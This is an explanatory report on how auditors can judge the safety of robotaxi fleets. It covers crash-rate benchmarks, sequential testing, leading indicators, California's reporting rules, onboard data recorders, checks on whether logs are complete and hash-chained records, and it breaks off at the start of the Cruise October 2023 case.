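Whether driverless cars appear safer than human drivers can depend on which crashes are counted. Teoh and colleagues had 372 reports of driverless Waymo crashes. Counting them all would have put Waymo's rate roughly 80% above the human rate, because companies had to report contacts that no motorist would mention to the police. They judged 25 of the crashes definitely reportable and 39 possibly reportable, and counted both groups to be conservative. That put Waymo's rate 68% below the human rate. Counting only the 25 would have put it 88% below.

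Differences in time of day may bias the comparison against Waymo. Human crash rates are higher late at night, and 41% of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened in the dark, compared with 27% of the human drivers' crashes. If Waymo's cars do more of their driving at night than humans do, an all-day benchmark understates how often humans would crash driving the same hours. Neither study could correct for this, because the human mileage figures are not broken down by hour.

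Waymo's cars sometimes drive empty, which lowers their injury-crash rate because there are no occupants to injure. Teoh and colleagues counted 64 crashes, 31 of which involved a Waymo with nobody in it. Waymo's best reply is that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes that set off an airbag fell by as much as injury crashes did.

The 2025 Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation (RAVE) checklist includes many of these problems. It covers whether a study matched the crash definitions, driving conditions and units on both sides of the comparison, disclosed its methods and interpreted its results fairly. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, adds that evaluators should publish their benchmarks before much mileage accumulates, along with a calculation of when they expect a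 significant result.

The checklist is a sound starting point for an auditor, and an international standard based on it is in preparation. Waymo employees co-wrote it with Teoh, Kidd and others. A study that satisfies it has followed an agreed method, but an auditor still has to check separately whether the data are complete.

### What federal crash reports can support

Most American studies take their crash data from NHTSA's Standing General Order, which since 2021 has required companies to report crashes in which automation was engaged in the 30 seconds before the crash. NHTSA wanted the reports mainly to find defects, and they are good for that. An auditor can also use them to see which kinds of crash deserve a closer look.

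Companies' crash reports to NHTSA cannot be used to calculate a crash rate, because companies do not have to report their mileage. Teoh and colleagues identified driverless crashes that police might have heard about, 41 involving Cruise, which stopped driverless operations in October 2023, and 64 involving Waymo. Those counts do not show which company drove more safely. Trends are also hard to read because NHTSA raised the damage threshold for reports in June 2025, so a fall in the count after that date may reflect the new rule. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, concluded in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the reporting system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

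*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crash types instead of the crash rate, so it can use the reports without mileage. It covers 2,450 incidents from all operators, 828 of which had human data to compare with. Single-vehicle crashes and turns across another vehicle's path made up a smaller share than among human drivers. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars struck another vehicle about 0.12 times as often as another vehicle struck them (0.05 to 0.23). For human drivers the ratio is 1. This is useful evidence about companies that publish no mileage, but a fleet with a reassuring mix of crashes could still crash too often.

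Jang also found two ways the data can mislead researchers. Waymo records its driverless cars as having no operator, while Cruise recorded a remote one, so a researcher who selects "none" gets 455 Waymo crashes and one from another company. Companies towed only their own car in 791 crashes and the other vehicle in 159, probably because they collect any car that cannot resume driving. Towing is therefore a poor measure of crash severity for robotaxis.

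The written accounts may also mislead auditors about which vehicle struck the other. In 26 cases, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but when Jang used a language model to classify the accounts, it classified only 7 of them that way. Jang attributes this to the wording, since the operators write the accounts. An auditor who relies on them, with or without software, may adopt the company's view of the crash.

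In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) treat such problems as one general error, that of using data collected for compliance as if they were designed for comparison. They describe five mismatches. The recorded event may not represent the ability in question, the exposure may be missing, the conditions may differ from those in the claim, the recording process may miss or distort events, and the party that controls the data may have an interest in the result.

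Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract", which states the claim first and then the evidence it needs. For a robotaxi, the claim might be that the current software causes fewer injury crashes per mile than local drivers on surface streets in Phoenix. The contract would then specify what counts as an injury crash, who certifies the mileage, which streets and hours the benchmark covers, how the operator detects crashes, and who outside the company can repeat the analysis. Waymo's published figures would meet much of this, but they combine all software versions, so they would not support a claim about one version. Lin and colleagues have not tested the idea in a real audit, but it takes little effort and exposes gaps before anyone has seen a result.

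### New software and old miles

The Poisson model assumes a constant crash rate, but a software update may change that rate. Betschinske and colleagues say that when a system fails a road test and engineers modify it, the test has to start again. Waymo combines data from all its software versions, arguing that separating them would weaken the statistics and that most of the miles are recent. This is a reasonable way to measure the service's overall effect on road injuries, but a poor way to judge the software now in use.

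Suppose a new software version triples Waymo's injury crash rate, from 0.67 to 2 per million miles, and drives 10 million miles before anyone reacts. It would have 20 injury crashes, where the old version would have had about 7. Combined with the previous 271 million miles, those results would raise the overall rate only from 0.67 to 0.72, and the published reduction would fall from 82% to 81%. The change is clear when the new version is assessed separately, because the old rate would produce 20 or more crashes in 10 million miles only about one time in 40,000. An auditor therefore needs crashes and miles for each version. With a fleet as large as Waymo's, even two weeks of this data can reveal a serious decline in safety.

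Checking crash rates every week raises the risk of a false alarm. A test with a 5% risk carries that risk only if the auditor checks once, at a time fixed in advance. With ten equally spaced checks of a growing record, the risk rises to about 19%, and with fifty to about 32%. If the checks never stop, a false alarm eventually becomes certain. Repeated checking also favours an operator who keeps extending a failed test until the fleet passes.

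In 1945 the statistician Abraham Wald published a test that solves this, the sequential probability ratio test. The auditor chooses an acceptable rate, *λ*₀, and an unacceptable one, *λ*₁, before monitoring starts. After *x* crashes in *n* million miles, the auditor calculates

*R* = (*λ*₁/*λ*₀)^*x* × e^(−(*λ*₁ − *λ*₀)*n*).

*R* is the probability of the record under the unacceptable crash rate divided by its probability under the acceptable rate, *λ*₀. It rises with each crash and falls with each mile without one. The auditor raises the alarm if *R* reaches 20. If the true rate is *λ*₀, the average value of *R* stays at 1 however long the monitoring lasts, so *R* has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The risk of a false alarm therefore stays within 5% even if the auditor checks *R* after every mile.

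For Waymo's injury crashes, the acceptable rate might be 0.67 per million miles and the unacceptable rate double that, so that each crash doubles *R*. After 10 million miles, it takes 14 crashes to raise the alarm, compared with 12 for a single test planned for that point, because the auditor can check the results at any time. If the rate had doubled, the alarm would typically come after about two weeks of driving. Wald's test can also end with the auditor accepting the new version, which happens if *R* falls to 1/20. This takes about 15 million miles on average if the new version's rate is still 0.67.

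Betschinske and colleagues rate sequential testing as ready to use and applicable without access to a system's internal workings. Its main weakness is that it is designed to detect an increase of the size the auditor had in mind. With these settings, an increase of less than about 44% will probably never trigger the alarm, and the system may even pass the test. The rate can also change for reasons unrelated to the software, such as expansion into a harder city. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) describes a related tool, the confidence sequence, a series of intervals that remain valid together however often someone checks them. *Anytime-Valid Continuous-Time Confidence Processes for Inhomogeneous Poisson Processes* (2024) extends this approach to events whose rate varies over time.

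No sequential method can quickly detect a change in the rate of very rare events. Waymo's three serious-injury crashes are a rate of one per 90 million miles. If a new software version tripled that rate, Wald's test would need about 210 million miles to detect it, or about eight months at the current pace. Waymo would probably have replaced the software again by then, so an auditor who wants to protect people from the worst crashes also has to measure the events that precede them.

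## Which warning signs should be measured before crashes happen?

Waymo's crash figures did not reveal its eleven entries into closed freeway lanes in autumn 2026, because the cars hit nobody. Auditors need leading indicators to catch such faults, especially in small fleets, which take longest to build up a crash record. In *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance*, a report for Britain's Department for Transport, Perren, Reed and colleagues (2022) calculated that 100 low-speed shuttles, driving day and night at 20 mph, would need almost 35 years to show that they kill no more people per mile than ordinary traffic on British urban roads. Near misses and broken traffic rules accumulate much faster, but it is harder to establish which of them predict later harm.

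### The main families

Perren and colleagues sort leading indicators by what they describe: how the vehicle moves, how close it comes to others, whether its systems are working, whether it behaves appropriately, and how safe its users feel. A proposal listed on GlobalAutoRegs would refer manufacturers under the UN rules to existing industry guides to such metrics. The table gives the indicators an auditor is most likely to need, with units that suit a fleet.

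| Indicator | Definition | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | Time until two road users would collide if neither changed speed or direction | Seconds, or approaches below a set time per 1,000 miles |
| Following distance (distance headway) | Distance to the vehicle ahead | Metres |
| Hard braking | Braking beyond a set strength and duration | Events per 1,000 miles |
| Traffic-rule breaches | Failures to obey a particular rule | Breaches per 1,000 encounters in which the rule applied |
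| Operation outside the ODD | Driving in places or conditions for which the makers did not design the system | Miles outside per million miles driven |
| Failures to reach a minimal risk condition | Attempts at a safe stop that do not end in one | Percentage of attempts |
| Calls for remote assistance | Requests from a car for information or confirmation | Requests per 1,000 miles |
| Perception errors | Objects that the system missed or misidentified, according to people who review the recordings | Errors per 1,000 objects of that type |

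Time to collision is the gap between two vehicles divided by their closing speed. A car 30 metres behind a lorry and travelling 6 metres per second faster has 5 seconds. But two cars travelling 5 metres apart at 70 mph have an infinite time to collision because the gap isn't closing, so auditors also need to measure following distance. For paths that cross, *How good are deep learning methods for automated road safety analysis* (2025) describes post-encroachment time, the interval between one road user leaving the crossing zone and the other arriving there.

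Measuring hard braking requires a threshold, and California counts any deceleration above 5 metres per second squared that lasts at least half a second and reduces the car's speed by at least 3 metres per second, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more. The count includes good driving, such as braking for a child, as well as bad driving, such as braking for a plastic bag, when the car may be hit from behind. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), NHTSA investigated Cruise over inappropriate hard braking after several rear-end collisions, and closed the case in 2024 after a software recall. California asks companies what type of object the car perceived when it braked, which helps to separate appropriate braking from inappropriate braking. However, its definition excludes slower streets,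 where a car is more likely to meet pedestrians.

The choice of denominator can reverse a comparison of how often fleets break traffic rules. Suppose two fleets each illegally pass five stopped school buses in a million miles. If one fleet met 5,000 such buses and the other met 50, the first broke the rule 0.1% of the time and the second 10% of the time.

Perren and colleagues treat driving outside the ODD as a possible sign of poor planning or perception, though it is not always the software's fault, since fog can form around a moving car. They also suggest watching for cars that often operate close to the ODD's limits. Calls for remote assistance are even harder to interpret. They may increase because the software has become worse or more cautious, or because the fleet has moved to harder streets, and they may decrease because the software is not requesting help when it should.

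Perception errors require human review, because a car cannot report a pedestrian it never detected. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the methods behind a BMW system that drives in motorway traffic jams, and uses a simplified example to show how much such a review can reveal. Three different sensors encounter 1,000 pedestrians. One misses none, another misses one and the third misses two. The car brakes if at least two sensors detect the pedestrian. If the sensors fail independently, the system misses about 1 pedestrian in 90,000. Reaching the same estimate by testing the car as a whole would take about 100,000 successful stops.

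The result depends on the sensors failing independently. If two of them had missed the same pedestrian, perhaps in heavy rain, the system's observed failure rate would have been 1 in 1,000, about 90 times worse. Reviewers therefore need to record which sensors failed together.

### From claim to threshold to action

An auditor cannot tell from a rate of two hard-braking events per 1,000 miles whether anything is wrong with a fleet. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, addresses this by tying each safety performance indicator (SPI) to a claim in the safety case. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, explain that an SPI compares a metric with a threshold, and that a breach counts as evidence against the claim. A claim can still be false while its SPI stays within the threshold. UL 4600 also does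 not accept lagging indicators alone.

A safety case is a tree of claims, with the overall claim of safety at the top and narrower claims below it. The narrower claims fail more often, but the results are less serious because other safeguards usually stop the fault before it hurts anyone. Indicators tied to the narrower claims can therefore give a warning while there is still time to act.

Schubert, Loba and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators*, use the example of an automated car that might fail to detect a person on a crossing. Some invented figures show how a safety performance indicator (SPI) for this example leads to a decision. The safety case claims that the cars detect a person at a crossing too late for ordinary braking at most once in 10,000 encounters. Each month, reviewers check a random sample of 50,000 encounters. If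 the true rate is exactly 1 in 10,000, they will find five late detections on average, and ten or more in only about 3% of months. The operator sets the alarm threshold at ten, which keeps false alarms rare, but if the true rate doubled, a month's sample would still fall below the threshold 46% of the time.

In March the reviewers find 14 late detections, 11 of them on wet nights. That breaches the threshold, so the operator can no longer rely on the claim. Ratiu and colleagues list possible restrictions, including lower speeds, a smaller operating area and, in an extreme case, grounding the fleet. Here the operator stops driving on wet nights the same day. Engineers then look for the cause, retrain the perception software and revise the safety case, adding a separate SPI for wet nights. The restriction remains until tests in those conditions support the claim again. A large fleet has to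 respond faster, because if its cars meet a million people at crossings each week, a rate of 14 late detections in 50,000 encounters means 280 late detections a week.

A monthly review may be too slow, and the car cannot measure its own missed detections as it drives. Schubert and colleagues suggest proxies the car can measure, such as the perception model's estimate of its own uncertainty, weather, time of day and speed. A proxy could trigger an alarm within hours, but someone has to keep checking that it still tracks the error rate that reviewers find.

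### Meta-SPIs

An indicator can stop working without anyone noticing, for instance if an update changes how the software fails. Ratiu and colleagues propose eight "meta-SPIs" to check whether the indicators and the operator's responses still work. One raises an alarm when a loss occurs even though every lower-level SPI was within its limit, and another when new breaches of an SPI arrive before staff have finished analysing earlier ones. Others detect breaches whose cause nobody can find, or breaches that continue after the operator has responded. If the limit had been zero closed-lane entries, this last check would have shown that Waymo's June update had not worked at the first entry of the autumn.

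Ratiu and colleagues have not yet validated their proposal and call the list incomplete. The check for losses without warning can raise an alarm only after a loss has happened.

### Do precursors predict harm?

Road safety researchers often picture traffic events as a pyramid, with deaths at the top, injuries and damage below them, and near misses further down. The pyramid does not establish that fewer near misses will mean proportionally fewer deaths. Perren and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet established how leading indicators for automated vehicles relate to harm, and that nobody could until the vehicles were in use.

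In October 2026 the European Commission presented a test of crash warning signs to the UN group that drafts the automated driving rules. The test used SHRP2, a large American study in which instruments recorded volunteers' everyday driving. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the data contained 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance headway separated crashes from normal driving with an area under the curve of 0.883, compared with 0.832 for time to collision.

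The curve shows how many crashes an indicator catches, and how much normal driving it wrongly flags, as the threshold changes. The area under the curve is the probability that the indicator rates a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect indicator would score 1.

Crashes are so rare that most alarms would be false, even though both of the Commission's scores are fairly high. At a suitable threshold, an indicator with a score of 0.883 typically catches about 80% of crashes and wrongly flags about 20% of normal driving. If one stretch of driving in 10,000 ends in a crash, a million stretches contain 100 crashes. The indicator would flag 80 of those, along with almost 200,000 stretches without a crash, so only about one alarm in 2,500 would be real.

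The timing of measurements also matters because time to collision reaches zero in every collision by definition, as Perren and colleagues point out. An indicator could therefore separate crashes from normal driving just by detecting a crash already under way. It would forecast harm only if a fleet or software version with more close approaches this month went on to have more injury crashes.

SHRP2 also recorded human drivers, whose crashes often have different causes from those of software. A robotaxi that always keeps a long gap would look safe on both indicators, yet it could still hit someone who had been hidden from view. Software that reacts within a tenth of a second might also be safe at a distance that would be reckless for a human driver. *SynSHRP2* (2025), a dataset based on SHRP2, shows that SHRP2's crash categories extend down to low-risk tyre strikes, such as wheels hitting kerbs.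 If the Commission's 1,402 crashes include these, part of its result concerns minor impacts.

The Commission plans to use more datasets and collect field data, and has proposed adding leading indicators to the UN rules. A more convincing test would compare several software versions, using each version's indicators to predict its later injury crashes. At Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, a version that drives 30 million miles would have about 20, enough to reveal a large difference between versions. A small fleet would have to rely on the relationship between indicators and crashes found in a larger fleet, whose software may fail in different ways. UL 4600 strongly recommends comparing predictions from leading metrics with later results from lagging metrics, and recalibrating the leading ones.

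An auditor can report a broken traffic rule or a drive outside the system's operational design domain as a failure in itself, without proof that it predicts harm. Close approaches and hard braking, however, matter mainly if they predict harm. Until someone shows that they do for automated vehicles, an auditor should use them to choose which recordings to examine, not to pass or fail a system.

### California's disengagement reports

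For years, companies testing automated vehicles in California had to report disengagements, which were occasions when the automation switched off because it had failed or because safety required the test driver to take over. As Lin and colleagues point out, the California DMV never designed the figures to rank companies, though they looked like a ranking. A company with cautious test drivers on difficult streets could look worse than one whose drivers stayed on easy roads and waited until the last moment to intervene, so a lower number could result from more dangerous testing. Companies with deployment permits did not have to report disengagements, so the figures excluded commercial services.

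The state has now abolished these reports. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says that they gave no meaningful insight into safety because they included routine and precautionary takeovers. Rules approved on 28 April 2026 replace them with data on system failures, immobilisations, hard braking and mileage. The California State Assembly paper says that companies with testing or deployment permits must report all of these except hard braking, which only companies with testing permits must report.

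Under the California DMV's testing rules, companies must report system failures, immobilisations and mileage every month, and must say so if there was nothing to report. These duties began 120 days after the rules took effect, so by December there can be only a few months of data. A system failure is a malfunction that prevents the software from driving reliably on a sustained basis. Companies must report each time a test driver takes over because of one, even if a simulation predicts that no crash would have followed. An immobilisation is a stop in an active lane after which someone has to retrieve the driverless car or drive it, either in person or remotely. Companies must report how long the stop lasted and whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle or stood on rail tracks.

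The new measures are better because monthly mileage lets auditors calculate rates, and the definitions depend less on how cautious the test driver is. They may still miss important events. If a test driver grabs the wheel because the software has misjudged a cyclist, the company could argue that nothing malfunctioned. Long stops may also go uncounted. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more but eventually completed their trips. It is unclear how many of these stops would count as immobilisations, so an auditor should ask for a separate count of long stops.

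Companies had asked for the system-failure measure to replace disengagements. The DMV also dropped a proposal to require them to explain the cause of every hard-braking event when they apply to change a driverless testing permit, because it would have required too much manual work. That may be reasonable for routine reporting, but an auditor can still ask for explanations of a sample of these events.

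### How operators can game an indicator

Once an indicator affects a permit, the operator has a reason to improve the number whether or not safety improves. This need not be dishonest, since engineers naturally tune software to the measures managers watch. Suppose an operator limits braking to 4.9 metres per second squared, just below California's hard-braking threshold. It would record no hard-braking events, but a car at 50 km/h would need about 20 metres to stop, compared with 14 metres if it braked at 7 metres per second squared. An operator can also reduce calls for remote assistance by letting cars act at lower confidence levels, or reduce rule breaches per mile by adding easy freeway miles.

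Auditors can make gaming harder by pairing indicators. An operator that softens its braking will probably have more close approaches, and one whose cars seldom ask for help may have more wrong decisions. Seeing the full range of values also helps. If the operator hands over every braking event above 3 metres per second squared, auditors can easily spot a cluster at 4.9. Measuring rates per encounter removes most of the benefit of driving easy miles. As with the pass mark, the operator should fix its definitions in advance and recalculate the old figures if the definitions change.

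The auditor, not the operator, should draw the random sample of recordings for review. The auditor can also keep a few indicators secret until the audit, because nobody can tune software to an unknown measure. Operators could fairly object to being failed on a standard they have never seen, but a poor result on a secret indicator could still justify a closer look.

Police records and emergency calls provide another check. California police can now issue a notice of noncompliance when an automated vehicle breaks a traffic rule. The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as a priority. The police don't have to send the DMV a copy, so an auditor should ask them for their own records. Emergency calls about stalled cars are also useful, though they probably cover only a fraction of such stops, because many happen late at night when few people are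 there to see them.

Penalties discourage false reporting. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* allows the department to suspend or revoke a deployment permit if a company submits incorrect or misleading information, including in its data reports. That rule may not apply to an operator that reports accurately but has tuned its cars to brake at 4.9. To detect this, an auditor has to compare the indicators with injuries over time and stop relying on any indicator that keeps improving while the injury rate does not.

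## What must be recorded, and how can an auditor check that the records are complete?

An auditor who compares hard braking with injuries, or one software version with the next, depends on records that the operator designs, collects and stores. If crashes are missing from the log, the calculated crash rate will be too low. The auditor therefore has to specify the records before the audit period starts, and later estimate how much is missing from them.

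### The records and the questions they answer

| Record | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Software, model and map version, with the time of installation on each car | Which version was driving? |
| System mode | Who or what was in control, and was the car inside its operational design domain? |
| Sensor data | What was there to detect? |
| Detected objects and predicted paths | Which objects did the software register, and where did it predict they would go? |
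| Chosen manoeuvre | What did the software select, and when? |
| Faults | Was a sensor, computer or brake working badly at the time? |
| Remote assistants' screens, messages and delays | What did the assistant see, how old was the picture, and what was the answer? |
| Maintenance | When did staff last clean, align or replace the part? |
| Exposure logs | In how many miles, hours and encounters could the event have happened? |

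The middle rows could show whether the cars recognised the construction zone, which Waymo's filing on the closed-lane entries in the Bay Area left unclear. If the list of detected objects for those minutes contains the cones and the closure, the software recognised the roadworks but still directed the cars into them. If it doesn't, the failure came earlier, in perception.

Records of remote assistance need particularly precise timestamps. Suppose a car sends a picture that takes 0.8 seconds to reach the assistant's screen. The assistant takes 3 seconds to confirm the car's plan, and the answer takes 0.4 seconds to return. By then the picture is 4.2 seconds old, and a pedestrian has had time to walk about 6 metres. An auditor who has only the word "confirmed" can't tell whether the assistant overlooked the pedestrian or never had the chance to see her. The clocks in the car and the control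 room must also be synchronised, or the delays can't be measured reliably.

A log can list every event and still omit details an auditor needs. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) discusses AI programs that operate other software rather than vehicles, but its distinction between coverage and fidelity applies here too. Coverage is whether an action appears in the record at all, and fidelity is whether the record has enough detail to reconstruct it. The paper also gives an auditor three possible verdicts on a rule: complied, violated, or undecidable from the record. If a log gives a car's speed and its distance from every school bus but omits whether the bus's red lights were flashing, the auditor can't decide whether the car obeyed the law on stopping for school buses, however many entries the log contains.

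### The data recorder in UN Regulation No. 185

The new UN regulation will require each automated vehicle to carry a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). Its Annex 8 sets out the detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *EDR/DSSAD informal group status report to GRVA*. The recorder stores two kinds of data.

One necessary record is a running list of time-stamped events. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* summarises the working group's guidance, which includes turning the automation on or off, leaving the operational design domain, and fallback responses such as a safe stop. This list can establish who was responsible. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (Chen and Hynd, 2025) points out that in Britain, a record that the automation was in control makes the company behind it legally liable instead of the person in the car.

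The other kind is a short, detailed recording of the vehicle's motion and sensor data, triggered by an event such as a collision. The drafts had not specified whether images were compulsory. In April 2026 the working group agreed to require them from 7 seconds before the trigger to 7 seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* reports that UN experts changed the data recording specifications again before the vote in June. An auditor should therefore take the interval from the adopted annex, not the April proposal.

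Recorded data is of little use if nobody can get it out of the car. The draft of the companion global regulation required that the data be protected against manipulation and be practical to retrieve through an electronic interface, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Sidley. Retention matters as much, because under the older UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, a full recorder overwrites its oldest entries first. An auditor who arrives once a year may find only the most recent months, so the operator should copy the data to separate storage before it is overwritten.

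In October, Britain listed gaps in the regulation for the next phase of work to address, according to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs. The text does not specify which rules govern retrieval, and it does not require a record of remote termination, when someone remotely disables the automation until they lift the block. Without that record, a car that stops in a tunnel because a supervisor disabled its automation looks the same as one that broke down. By February, the working group had also not decided whether the storage must survive a fire, according to meeting notes on GlobalAutoRegs.

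### What a trigger misses

Most cars already have an event data recorder, which saves a few seconds of speed, braking and similar data around a crash. It typically records only when a crash is severe enough to fire the airbags, as Chen and Hynd explain, so it may miss a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist. UN Regulation No. 160, which governs these recorders, excludes the vehicle's identity, its location, and the date and time of the event from the recorded data. This protects drivers' privacy, but an auditor needs other evidence to match a recording to a police report.

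The DSSAD covers more events and more data, but its detailed recordings still depend on triggers. Waymo's eleven entries into closed lanes in the autumn involved no collisions, so a collision trigger would not have saved any data about them. Nor would it save data when a car passes a stopped school bus or misses a cyclist by 20 centimetres. Some triggers also depend on the software whose performance is in question. If that software fails to detect that the car has brushed against someone, it may not trigger a recording.

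Regulators have tried to extend recording to near misses. According to the document list on GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission proposed a time-to-collision trigger in November 2025, and vehicle manufacturers and suppliers submitted a position paper on it. By March 2026 the working group had moved near misses to its second phase because members still had to clarify the concept and what it would add to safety. The industry objects on practical grounds that sensitive triggers fill the memory. OICA and CLEPA's *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), from the international associations of vehicle manufacturers and parts suppliers, argues that sudden deceleration is too sensitive a trigger for recordings that a lorry must keep for months.

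That objection has some merit for a single vehicle with a fixed amount of memory. But a false alarm does much less harm here than in a pass mark, because a recorder that starts needlessly only wastes some storage.

A continuous fleet log doesn't need triggers. In 2017 the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box", a standard recorder modelled on aircraft flight recorders. It would continuously store a robot's sensor data and relevant internal states, including its decisions, for investigators to read after an accident. For a robotaxi fleet, the difficulty is the volume of data. If each car's sensors produced 1 gigabyte a second for ten hours a day, a fleet the size of Waymo's would generate about 160 million gigabytes daily. A log of positions, detected objects, manoeuvres and faults, at a ten-thousandth of that rate, would come to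 about 16,000 gigabytes a day, which a large company can easily keep.

But the compact log contains only what the software registered, so it can't reveal a pedestrian the car never detected. The operator therefore also has to keep some raw sensor data from times when nothing seemed to happen. The auditor could set a secret random schedule, and each car could save a ten-second clip of raw data at each scheduled time. If a dangerous behaviour appears in 1 clip in 10,000, reviewers need about 30,000 clips to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Those clips total about 83 hours, which several people could watch in a week.

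### When one model does all the driving

Many automated cars process sensor data in stages. One part of the software produces a list of objects, another predicts their paths, and a third chooses a manoeuvre. Engineers can read the output of each stage. In an end-to-end system, one AI model performs the whole task from perception to decision, so the log may contain only millions of uninterpreted numbers between the camera images and the steering command.

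At a UN meeting in Sydney in October 2026, Japan proposed an approach to regulating end-to-end systems. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan says these systems respond flexibly to traffic and reduce the need for costly detailed maps, but is concerned about how little of the decision process is visible, whether anyone can reproduce a result, and how investigators would find the cause of an accident. Under the proposal, regulators would identify the issues, discuss them along with possible requirements specific to these systems, and then amend the rules. The proposal does not yet contain a recording requirement.

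Logs are still useful mainly for replay, in which an engineer feeds the recorded sensor data into the same version of the model and checks whether it gives the same command. Small differences in timing or calculation can change a model's output, so the log must include the exact arrival time of each frame, the model's settings and any random numbers it used, as well as the images. Many models carry information forward from earlier frames, so a recording that starts 7 seconds before a crash may be too short to reproduce the decision unless the car saved the model's internal state when the recording began.

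Replay works best for the first instant. If the replayed model steers left where the real car went straight, the recorded images no longer show what its cameras would have seen, and a simulator has to generate new ones. The auditor then has to judge how realistic the simulator is.

Auditors can replay a situation many times, which they can't do with a human witness. If the model enters a closed lane in all of 200 replays with slightly varied timing, the fault is systematic. If it enters in 6, its chance of doing so in that situation is roughly 1% to 6%, and a single replay would probably not have revealed the fault. Engineers can also edit the input, for example by erasing the cones from the images. If the steering command stays the same, the cones probably had no influence on it. This is weaker evidence than a readable list of objects, because an edited image may affect the model in ways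 that a real empty road would not.

Some end-to-end models produce a list of objects alongside the steering command. An auditor should treat this list with caution, since the model may have learned to list the objects correctly without using the list to steer. With these models, an auditor can usually be more certain that the car behaves badly in a given situation, and how often, than why it does.

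### Testing the records for gaps

The most useful evidence of completeness comes from sources the operator doesn't control. Police reports, insurance claims, hospital records and roadside cameras all record events involving the fleet, but each is incomplete. Some crashes are never reported to the police or an insurer. Hospital records cover only injured people and may omit what hit them. A roadside camera records near misses as well as crashes, but only in one place.

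The auditor can use the overlap between two lists to estimate what both of them missed. Suppose the operator's log contains 90 collisions in a city, the police have 40 involving its cars, and 36 appear on both lists. The operator recorded 36 of the 40 collisions that the police knew about, or 90%. If it recorded the same share of all collisions, the true total is

90 × 40 / 36 = 100.

About ten are missing from the log. Four of them are on the police list, and the other six are on neither list. Because there are only 40 police reports, the operator's true share could plausibly be between 77% and 96%.

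The calculation assumes that a collision missing from one list is no more likely than any other to be missing from the second. That is doubtful for light contacts, which both the car and the police tend to miss, so the true total is probably higher than 100. The auditor can use claims or camera footage to check how much higher. The four collisions the auditor can identify are more useful than the estimate, because someone can find out why each one was not logged.

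Mileage needs the same check, since a fleet's crash rate looks lower if the operator overstates its miles. Odometer readings at each service give an independent total. If a car's log shows 61,200 miles and its odometer shows 62,000, 800 miles are missing from the log.

An auditor can easily find gaps in the operator's own data if each car numbers its records. If the series runs 10,481, 10,482, 10,485, two records are missing. But an auditor can't tell from the numbers alone that a log stopped early, as happens when a crash cuts the power. To make that loss detectable, the car can also log regular "still running" entries and a closing entry at the end of each trip. Similarly, Nian and colleagues note that when a record lacks a certain stage, the stage may never have occurred or nobody may have recorded it. They suggest explicit markers for the start and end of each stage, but regard the problem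 as unsolved.

Finally, the auditor can check the log against the raw data. Reviewers watch a random sample of footage, write down every event that should have produced an entry, and then look for those entries in the log. This tests the rules for what counts as an event, which sequence numbers can't do.

### A hash chain with three records

These checks find missing records, and a hash chain makes it hard to change old records secretly. A hash function turns any amount of data into a short fingerprint, and in a chain, each fingerprint also depends on the one before it. Nobody knows a practical way to find two sets of data with the same fingerprint under a good hash function, such as the widely used SHA-256.

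In a simplified example, a system keeps three records of a car's speed. It computes each fingerprint by multiplying the previous one by 7, adding the speed, and keeping the last two digits.

| Record | Speed (mph) | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 7 × 0 + 31 = 31 | 31 |
| 2 | 24 | 7 × 31 + 24 = 241 | 41 |
| 3 | 0 | 7 × 41 + 0 = 287 | 87 |

Suppose someone later changes the second speed from 24 to 14. Its fingerprint becomes 31, and the third becomes 7 × 31 + 0 = 217, which is cut to its last two digits, 17. An auditor who originally wrote down 87 can tell that the file has changed. This toy function is easy to cheat, since a speed of 124 gives the same fingerprint as 24. The real function has so many possible fingerprints that searching for another value with the same one is hopeless.

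An operator who holds the whole chain of records can alter one, recalculate every fingerprint after it and present a chain that looks intact. To detect this, the auditor must already hold a fingerprint from before the change. Sending the auditor the latest fingerprint every night protects all records up to the previous night. Nian and colleagues rank protection from none, through append-only logs and hash chains, to digitally signed records that outsiders can verify themselves. In their test on software agents, checking each action in advance and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. A car could avoid that delay by writing the log in parallel with driving.

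A hash chain cannot prove that a record was true when the car wrote it. If the software mistakes a cyclist for a pothole, the chain will preserve that error. It also cannot show that every event produced a record, that the operator has handed over every chain it has, or that company staff describe the contents accurately to an official.

### Cruise, October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph before it stopped with her underneath.

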